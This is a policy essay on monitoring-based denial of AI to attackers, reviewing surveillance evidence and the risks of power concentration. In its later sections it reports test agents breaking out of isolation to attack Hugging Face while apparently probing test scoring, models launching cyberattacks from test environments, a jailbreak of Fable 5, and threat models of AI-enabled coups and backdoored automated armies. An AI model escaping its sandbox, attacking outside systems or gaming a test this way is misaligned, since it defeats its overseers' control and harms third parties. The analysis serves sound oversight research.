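Better AI might lower the error rate of monitoring. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, but this is true only for a given error rate. If the two bell curves were further apart, a test could catch 99.99% of violators and flag only 100 innocent people in the million. How far apart they can get depends on how differently violators behave before they attack. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to write a thesis and someone who downloads it to plan an attack may do exactly the same things for weeks, and no analysis can tell them apart on that evidence.

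Their other reasons are more convincing. People learn which signals attract attention and avoid them, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on last year's behaviour gets worse. Officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerating them when their superiors want vigilance.

The main example is China's pandemic health code, which rated people green, yellow or red and could stop them from travelling or even leaving home. Some people went into quarantine on a red code without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect the resulting anger to the protests of November 2022 and the sudden easing of restrictions that December. But people were also protesting against the lockdowns themselves, and the economy was under strain, so it is hard to tell from this episode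 what effect wrong codes had.

They accept that AI is useful for confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but they think it is much less reliable at sifting millions of ordinary citizens for unknown threats. American counterterrorism provides some evidence on this.

### Bulk phone records and targeted interception

In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US government agency, reviewed two National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programmes, one that collected records on nearly everyone in the country and another that targeted particular foreigners.

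Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected the records of almost all American phone calls and kept them for five years. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. An analyst with reasonable suspicion about one number could look up its contacts and their contacts, which usually brought up the records of thousands of numbers.

After the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved these phone records. The board examined the 12 cases using classified material and sorted them by what the records had contributed, counting some in more than one category.

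| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

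The one newly identified suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, puts the sum at $8,500. The board knew of no case involving a threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation, and it recommended ending the programme. Two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, wrote dissents, which Free Government Information lists alongside the report.

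Defenders of the programme said it could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. But the NSA already knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies for records of calls to that number alone. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa, but it had not told the FBI.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA intercept the calls and emails of selected foreigners abroad. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that this programme provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases and helped existing investigations in about 20 more. The cases led to well over 100 arrests.

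Both programmes contributed to one investigation. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him, urgently asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he and others planned to bomb the subway. Zazi abandoned the plan when he learned the authorities were watching him. The bulk phone records supplied one number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

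So the programme that started from suspects did much better, but it was also large. It collected hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans who wrote to its targets, and no court approved the individual targets. The NSA may also have underused its phone records. Its analysts searched from only about 300 starting numbers a year, whereas the British security service MI5 made 20,042 applications in 2015 to use Britain's bulk records, which may cover different kinds of communication.

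Neither review measured how many plots the NSA missed. A list of successes doesn't show whether the authorities caught 20% of attackers or 99%, and permanently denying them AI depends on that percentage.

The lesson about starting from a suspect applies well to a secret AI laboratory. Its staff have to recruit colleagues, obtain chips and talk to each other, so an agency that identified one member could find the rest. The agency could also concentrate on tens of thousands of researchers instead of the whole population. But a person working alone with a downloaded model may never contact anyone the authorities are watching.

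### What cheap analysis would change

These programmes predate language models. Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents for the *Guardian*, says the NSA wanted to collect everything but could not analyse it all. He argues that current AI has removed this limit, and that whether a country has all-pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets.

He is probably right that a government could now afford to read far more of what it collects. But the main weakness the board found in the phone-records programme was the information itself, not a lack of analysts. The records mostly repeated what the FBI had learned in other ways, and when they confirmed details about known suspects, searching them quickly brought no tangible benefit.

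AI could make a much bigger difference to the monitoring of what people write. Anyone who read Zazi's emails would have been alarmed, but the NSA saw them only because he wrote to a man it was already monitoring. A language model that read everybody's email could have flagged them no matter who he wrote to. It would also have flagged chemistry students and crime novelists, and it would have missed anyone who used encryption or was more careful than Zazi.

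Hosted AI models are the easiest to monitor this way because the developer already has what users write. When someone runs a model at home, the authorities have to get into that person's computer to read anything. AI makes evidence easier to interpret, but whoever is monitoring still has to obtain it.

### Customer checks at banks

Banks have run know-your-customer checks for much longer than cloud companies or AI developers have. Banks run these checks, and report suspicious transactions, mainly to stop money laundering.

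In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities worldwide seized or froze much less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. This is only a rough guide to the value of bank checks, because it leaves out criminals whom banks turned away or who never tried to open an account. Bank records can also help convict someone even if nobody recovers the money, but a conviction comes after the crime, whereas denying AI to attackers is supposed to prevent it.

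A cloud company can tell as little about a customer's purpose from an order for computing as a bank can from a transfer of money. A company that makes DNA can tell more, because it can compare an order with the sequences of known pathogens, and few customers have a reason to order a dangerous sequence. AI might help banks and cloud companies dismiss innocent alerts more cheaply, but it cannot detect a purpose that leaves no trace in their records.

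Banks have one advantage over AI developers in monitoring, because a criminal with a lot of money usually has to put it through a bank at some point, whereas an attacker can avoid a developer's monitoring by downloading an open-weight model.

### What people stop reading

Monitoring can make people who have done nothing wrong avoid legal activities because they fear the consequences. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for one on Wikipedia after Snowden's revelations in June 2013.

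Penney took the Department of Homeland Security's list of keywords about terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching articles in English. He compared their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014, before and after the revelations. The average fell by about 19%, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

A simple average could hide trends that had started earlier, so Penney also fitted one line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, controlling for Wikipedia's total traffic. This model showed an immediate drop of almost 30%. Traffic fell even further for topics that survey respondents considered especially private, according to *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow.

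The timing and size of the drop make a chilling effect plausible, but the study had no true control group, because surveillance could have affected everyone. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have made people unusually curious about terrorism just before the leaks, in which case some of the drop would have happened anyway. It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. In Penney's first model, the long-term trend did not change significantly, but that model included two months when fighting in Gaza drew huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas.

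Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. Their answers averaged 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). So most of the effect may come from a minority who are quite worried.

A conversation with an AI model reveals much more about a person than a visit to an encyclopedia page, which suggests that monitoring it could have a stronger effect on behaviour. But many people confide in hosted models even though the companies say they keep and scan conversations. They might confide less if they learned that a government received the records.

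Virologists, security testers and others whose work touches on dangerous subjects would be among the most likely to stop asking. If they avoided useful questions, this would weaken defences as well as privacy. Some would switch to running an open-weight model on their own machine, where nobody could monitor them.

### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recruited well over 100,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people, with more in some areas than in others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) used this variation to estimate how spying affected people after the regime fell.

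The Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already troubled, so simply comparing heavily and lightly monitored counties would be misleading. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring areas on either side of administrative borders. Such areas tend to be alike in most ways, but different Stasi offices ran them and recruited informers at different rates. If the areas later diverged, spying is a likely cause.

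They found that more informers led to lasting distrust of other people and of institutions. Places with more informers also had lower incomes, more unemployment and fewer self-employed people after reunification. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), an earlier version of the study, found that people there also took part in fewer social activities and were more likely to move away, and that the economic effects lasted through the 1990s and 2000s. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), a still earlier version, reported fewer patents per person.

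This is better evidence of harm than Penney's study because it compares places and follows them for years. It also measures losses that people would suffer even if they did not value privacy for its own sake. But the Stasi could also ruin careers or imprison people for their opinions, and we can't tell from the study how much harm the surveillance would have done without those punishments.

The results apply best to monitoring that relies on colleagues. People in heavily monitored places probably stopped trusting each other because any friend could be an informer. Power meters on a chip cluster wouldn't create that suspicion, but whistleblower rewards and sting operations might, and MIRI researcher Scher includes both among his 28 ways of checking compliance. The harm would fall on a much smaller group than the East German population, but AI researchers also depend on sharing ideas with people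 they trust. The patent result is therefore a warning for them, though it appears only in the 2015 version.

AI could reduce the need for informers by reading messages and code directly. This might spare anyone from having to suspect their friends, but it would let the authorities watch many more people.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that modern AI surveillance can help a government prevent protests. The paper combines data on unrest in China with data on government purchases of facial-recognition systems. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts.

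Governments bought more facial recognition when their areas had unrest, and those areas had less unrest afterward. The records of unrest come from a database that relies on news reports. If officials who bought cameras also became better at suppressing the news, part of the apparent fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting.

Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that China's cameras did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. They also note that Iranian women kept defying the dress code in public after the government installed cameras to detect them. These cases are consistent with Beraja and colleagues, because a system can reduce ordinary unrest and still be unable to stop a large wave of it.

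Facial recognition is much better suited to suppressing protests than to finding secret AI projects. Protesters need large numbers and gather in public, where cameras can record them. A government can discourage a protest by identifying only some of those who attend, because many others will then stay home. To stop small attackers from misusing AI, it would have to find people who work in private, may act alone and are not afraid of punishment. A monitoring system could therefore be very useful for controlling the public and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

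An earlier version of the study, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021), also reports that firms with government contracts went on to develop more new products for commercial customers as well as for the state. This is compatible with the losses in East Germany, because that research measures the people living under surveillance rather than the firms selling it. The benefit to firms means that a government might see little economic reason to stop.

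### Controls on encryption software

The closest precedent for restricting dangerous code is the American attempt to control encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that products include a "backdoor", a built-in way for the government to read private messages.

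The US government opened a criminal investigation into Phil Zimmermann for releasing PGP, a free encryption program that had spread around the world over the internet. Prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of RSA, a widely used encryption method, to show how hard it was to treat a short piece of text as a weapon.

Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions on encryption. It became essential to online shopping and banking, and now protects ordinary people from many of the criminals officials were worried about.

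Publishing code is highly visible, so the authorities easily found out who had released PGP. They could do little about the people who copied it, because they could not see copies on private computers and any number of people might have one. AI would not change this much, since it could recognise copies on public websites, even disguised ones, but not those on private computers.

Open-weight models have the same weakness once released, but before release they are easier to control than encryption was, because far fewer people can train a frontier model. Any competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description, so suppressing one program achieved little.

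The harm from restricting a technology also depends on how useful the technology is. Encryption mostly protects its users, and restricting it left honest people more exposed to crime. Banning an AI model that finds software flaws could do similar harm, because the model can also protect people. The argument against restriction is weaker for detailed help with making a pathogen, which few people need for legitimate work.

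## Who gains power under denial, and who gains it without it

The American encryption controls ended because judges and later officials could overrule the people who had imposed them. Permanent AI denial would need controls that last, so it matters who would run them and whether anyone could still overrule those people. Denial could give unusual power to a government that licenses models, to the few companies it approves, or to an international council. Letting AI spread carries a similar risk, because the first group to build a superintelligence might not answer to anyone.

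### A government that can switch models off

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that strict denial would require the government to license AI models, which would give it continuing authority over what companies may release. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could already use export law to withdraw a model.

On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get an export licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the more powerful model underneath it. The government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and called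 the order disproportionate, but it disabled both models worldwide, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.

The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted American organisations. Neither side described the technical changes behind the decision.

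The order may have been justified, since a jailbroken model with strong hacking skills is a real danger, and the government lifted it fairly quickly. But outsiders cannot check whether it was justified. Anthropic was suing the same administration over a separate matter at the time. These reports don't show that the suspension was a punishment, but a government that can shut down a company's main product without publishing its evidence could easily use that power to punish.

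### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The lawsuits concerned limits on the military's use of Claude. According to the company's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy that restricted some uses, and six months later insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

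In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label governments generally reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. Hegseth issued separate designations under two laws. In August a California judge found one to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

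The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude and was not trying to keep AI from attackers, so the case is weak evidence about how well denial works. It is much better evidence about capture, because officials used a national-security power against an American company that had refused to help with mass surveillance. The appeals judges thought Hegseth was reacting to failed contract negotiations, not to Anthropic's public criticism, but the refusal was central to those negotiations.

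The damage was limited because Anthropic could still sell to other government agencies and to the public. If it had needed a licence to release any model, the same quarrel might have closed the company.

The Pentagon's position also raises a fair question about how much power an AI company should have over government operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised national-security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Many people would welcome a company's refusal to help with mass surveillance but still object to letting its executives decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out.

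### A few approved companies

Denial leaves the strongest models with a few developers, which brings them customers and political influence. These developers may also keep their newest systems for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who shares unrestricted access to the company's next model with a few trusted researchers and gradually uses it to take power. An ordinary coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot, but advanced AI could do much of their work.

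Companies already keep unreleased models to themselves, so this danger exists even without denial. But denial would lengthen their lead, and anyone trying to detect or resist such a plot would have to use weaker AI.

Approved companies can also do harm by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download, without being told to. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

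No customer check or ban on publishing weights would have prevented this, because OpenAI was entitled to have and test the model. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Leicht adds that Anthropic's systems have launched cyberattacks from the test environments of Britain's AISI, so even official testers can lose control of a model.

Leicht warns against using these accidents as an argument for wide access, even though they may seem to show that denial protects the wrong people. The most safety-conscious organisations are having the worst accidents because they have the strongest models. He expects much more damage once careless developers and criminals have similar systems. The break-in is therefore a reason to supervise approved developers closely. Approving more developers would spread power more widely, but it would also create more places where a test could go wrong.

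So far, much of that supervision is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. The accord might have helped with something like the Hugging Face break-in if an auditor had checked the test environment first. It protects much less against an executive who wants power, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise.

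### A council led by two states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI's team, would put the United States and China in charge of a worldwide halt. The team wants few parties to have a say over changes to the rules, so that the council can react quickly. As a result, most of the world would live under rules it could not block.

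The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to world government partly because people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. MIRI's council would control only AI, so people could still move for better taxes, schools or courts. But an AI researcher whose project the council banned could not legally pursue it in any member country.

Rivalry between the two leading states would give them some protection from each other, since each could veto the other's attempts to use the council for its own advantage. It would protect everyone else less, because the United States and China might both want to keep strong AI away from a company in Brazil, and neither would have much reason to protect the other's dissidents.

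### How temporary power could become permanent

Most abuses of power eventually end, because rulers lose wars, lose elections or die. Lock-in means that one group's power becomes so secure that nobody can later remove it. Bostrom's worry about a world government as a single point of failure is a worry about lock-in, and the economist Caplan (2008) treats lock-in as a global catastrophic risk in its own right in *The totalitarian threat*. According to *The totalitarian threat*, the governments of Russia, Germany and China together killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. They needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

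Caplan thinks totalitarian states have trouble with succession. To last, a regime needs each new generation of leaders to share the old one's convictions. But a regime with freer rivals must let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Econlib (2005) quotes him as saying that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. With no rivals, a regime could shut out foreign ideas without falling behind.

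In Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.5% per century. He calls the figure a guess, and he made it long before modern AI. He also argued that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could create the conditions for a worse one.

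AI could weaken other limits on rulers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that governments depend on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the regime. This limits how badly a government can treat the population they come from. If machines replaced police and soldiers, the ruler would no longer need their consent, and better surveillance could help the government stop protests before they became large enough to matter.

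Someone other than the legitimate government might control such machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over an automated army, including political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions planted by an insider, and cyberattacks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call a seizure of power that relies on such systems an "AI-enabled coup" (*AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025). Such a coup would need far fewer people than past coups did.

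The same technology might solve Caplan's succession problem. An AI system that enforced a dead ruler's instructions would not abandon them, as a human successor might after exposure to foreign ideas. A closed country with automated scientists might also keep up with its rivals without sending anyone abroad to study.

In *Into the darkness?*, the political philosopher Bertram (2026) fears, but does not predict, that this could make resistance impossible. He imagines police finding refugees in a basement because the building's smart meters show unusual readings. In China, facial recognition seems to reduce ordinary unrest but did not prevent the protests of 2022, which suggests that today's tools are not powerful enough to make resistance impossible. Automated police and soldiers would be a much bigger change than better cameras, and evidence from past surveillance does not show what would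 happen once a ruler had them.

A dictator could acquire all this without a policy of denying AI to attackers. But a policy that involved watching people would give him some of the equipment, and a worldwide one could remove the outside competition that Caplan's hope depends on.

### Wide access as a check on rulers

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, thinks people living under such rulers need AI of their own. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, he imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, a company holds a record of her plans, which her government could demand or a spy could steal. She might also be unable to subscribe, because companies generally want a card from a bank they trust, which excludes billions of people. An open-weight model on her own laptop requires no subscription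 and leaves no record with a company.

Gladstein says, based on two years of training activists, that nobody can fight an AI-powered dictator without AI. The foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of well-known campaigners, and activists have used AI to develop apps for the families of political prisoners, tools for organising protests more securely and ways to communicate when the internet is down.

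His argument about privacy is strong. If people avoid reading about sensitive subjects when they think a government is watching, they are unlikely to plan a protest on a monitored service. But his evidence is his own experience, which shows that activists can produce more but doesn't show that they win more often. He also concedes that running AI locally is at an early stage, because models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need.

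The bigger problem is that the dictator can download the same model, and he also has more chips, more data and a police force. Open weights help both sides, and Gladstein does not establish that they help the dissident more. A private model doesn't hide a protest from the police either, since the dissident still has to tell other people where to meet.

He is more convincing about the narrower danger that officials and companies keep the best AI while everyone else loses access to what they already have. Several denial proposals would not cause this. Hendrycks and colleagues would ban publishing the weights of models with expert virology skills, which the dissident does not need to organise a march. She would lose little from the ban if developers could reliably leave those skills out of a good general assistant. MIRI's halt would let her keep using existing models and, if her government obeyed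 it, would stop the government from getting better ones.

Gladstein should most fear permanent tiered access, in which security agencies always have the model that everyone else gets next year. American policy on open weights is still unsettled. Leicht describes officials as "flirting with restrictions on open source", but the export rule of November 2026 removed a control on model weights.

### Whether an unrestricted race would be worse

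MIRI's team admits that governments could abuse its plan, particularly the centralised data centres, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers, but argues that doing nothing is far more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people might control it, and they might have unrivalled economic, military and technological power. A halt would give governments time to decide who should control such a system before anyone has one.

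This reply depends on the company being able to control what it builds, and the team thinks developers are not on track to achieve that. On the team's view, then, a race would most likely end with nobody in control. That is a reason to want a halt, but it also makes tyranny by a company's owners less likely than the reply implies.

Invented numbers can illustrate the comparison. If a race has a 10% chance of producing a superintelligence that its owners can control, and they then have a 50% chance of using it to take lasting power, the race carries a 5% risk of permanent tyranny. A 50-year halt would carry about the same risk if there were a 0.1% chance each year that someone would permanently capture the system enforcing it. At 0.2% a year, the halt would carry nearly twice the race's risk of permanent tyranny.

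Nobody can estimate these chances to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the claim that the race is "far" worse for liberty rests on judgement. The calculation also leaves out extinction, which is the team's main reason for a halt. After the halt ends, somebody may still build a superintelligence, so the risk from the race returns unless governments have used the time well.

Events in 2026 suggest that the team was too pessimistic about public oversight, at least in the United States. It wrote in 2025 that a private company would probably build superintelligence with little supervision. A year later, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with one order. But Anthropic had already finished building them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* is about what a company might do with a system before disclosing that it exists, and export controls on customers would not prevent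 that.

A race might also end with several companies or countries at about the same level, each able to restrain the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that this could fail if the leader turns a temporary advantage into a permanent one, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping national and international rules in its favour. Whether the leader could do this depends mainly on how large its lead becomes. Open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones, so no company currently seems close to that kind of dominance. If AI systems began to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might be enough.

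### Leicht's case for dividing the power

Leicht thinks the argument over whether the state should control frontier AI is nearly settled, because the state will take control anyway. Governments have taken control of tanks, missiles and supercomputers. Encryption escaped state control because it was so intangible, but frontier AI depends on large data centres, huge investments and the government's goodwill. Officials will ask whether somebody could steal, copy or jailbreak a model. Companies can only answer that this would take time or probably won't happen often, and Leicht expects neither spies nor frightened politicians to accept that.

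He also thinks such control could last. A government with the best AI could use it to monitor chips and find anyone catching up. The process begins without any new law, when officials tell developers what they want and the developers agree, partly because they fear what would happen if they refused.

He describes his attitude as "optimistic fatalism". He accepts that some security measures are needed, and wants them to divide power between intelligence agencies and civilian ones, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside organisations. Otherwise, the intelligence services or whichever political appointees are in office may end up controlling frontier AI.

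Events in 2026 fit his prediction fairly well. He says that governments often reverse half of what they do in a hurry but that some of it usually remains in force, and Mythos 5 stayed restricted when Fable 5 came back. The voluntary accord and the removal of the control on weights are evidence that full state control is not inevitable.

His claim that control could last is plausible for frontier models but much less so for older ones that anyone can download. A government could therefore gain enormous power over the leading companies and still be unable to keep a dangerous older model away from a terrorist. Citizens would then bear the political risks of denial with little protection from attackers. Leicht's proposal would reduce the danger from the government in that case, but not from the terrorist.

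### Safeguards against capture

Promising not to abuse a power is not enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use advanced AI to destroy them, gives two reasons. Leaders and their aims change, and a penalty that would deter a government today may look trivial compared with what it could gain once it has overwhelming power. Both reasons apply equally to a government's promises to its own citizens.

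A safeguard can attach consequences to breaking a promise, or it can be a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes the promise very hard or impossible to break. Most legal safeguards only attach consequences. None of the five below completely closes any of the three routes to concentrated power.

| Safeguard | Government licensing | Approved companies | International council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow legal scope | Helps if judges enforce it | Little effect | Helps if both leading states respect it |
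| Courts | Help against long-lasting measures | Little effect before harm occurs | Weak against two superpowers |
| Expiry dates | Help against emergency powers | Little effect | Help against emergency powers |
| Several parties' consent | Strong if the parties are independent | Could limit access to unreleased models | Protects the two states from each other |
| Public reporting | Makes the other safeguards work better | Exposes accidents and secret use | Makes the other safeguards work better |

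Narrow scope depends on small details of wording. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the law in the Washington case covers people who may sabotage software, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation, in such a list, must also be malicious. The judges held instead that the law applies to what a company does, whatever its motive. The law firm asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection could now count as a supply-chain risk. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic objected to "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

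A denial law could avoid this problem by naming the dangerous capability and stating that a supplier's openly declared limits are not grounds for punishment. Keeping the law's scope narrow over time would be harder, because the projects it is meant to catch keep getting smaller.

Anthropic won in court in California, but almost six months after the designation, and the Washington case was still unsettled after more than eight months. At that speed, judges can do little about an order like the one against Fable 5, which ended after 18 days. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration asked the full court in November not to rehear the Washington case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured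 the executive in three major cases since 2018. The appeals judges also excused the lack of a proper hearing because the matter was urgent, and a government can nearly always claim urgency when dealing with dangerous AI.

An expiry date makes officials justify keeping a power, rather than leaving their opponents to find a way to end it. The 30-day limit on emergency changes in MIRI's draft works this way, but the same limit would have made no difference to Fable 5. Expiry also works badly for some parts of denial. If a ban on publishing dangerous weights lapsed for a week, one developer could publish them and nobody could take them back. Expiry dates are better suited to powers to search, monitor or suspend people and companies.

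Requiring several parties to agree can be very effective at preventing abuse, but the voting rule matters. Suppose three bodies vote on whether to suspend a model, and each independently has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of approving an abusive suspension and the same chance of rejecting a necessary one. If all three had to approve, only 0.1% of abusive suspensions would pass, but 27% of necessary ones would be blocked. If two approvals were enough, both error rates would be 2.8%. These results depend on the bodies being independent. If one president appointed all three, an abusive suspension might go through nearly 10% of the time under either rule, which is a good argument for Leicht's plan to involve Congress and outside organisations.

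Who gains power also depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Under Aguirre's scheme, chips stop working unless somebody renews their permission. If every party had to agree to each renewal, any one of them could shut the chips down, but if one party could renew alone, whoever captured that party could keep a forbidden project going. A system that needs several separate keys comes closest to a foreclosure guarantee, because a new leader could not simply order it to work differently. But somebody has to choose who holds the keys, and in MIRI's council the only holders at first would be two governments.

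Inside a company, a similar rule could bar any executive from using an unreleased model without approval from someone outside management. This would most directly address the coup described in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. It would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had approved the test.

Public reporting doesn't force anyone to act, but judges, legislators and voters can't act on what they don't know about. A government could publish how many models it had suspended, on what legal basis and for how long, without explaining how any jailbreak worked. The US government cited a jailbreak for Fable 5, but *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) still described the controls as unexplained when they ended. Reporting also reveals more of what happens inside companies than the other safeguards do. METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in, published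 about six weeks after the attack, gave outsiders a detailed description of something that had begun in a private test. Reporting would help against a planned seizure of power only if developers told someone outside the company about their strongest systems while those systems were still secret.
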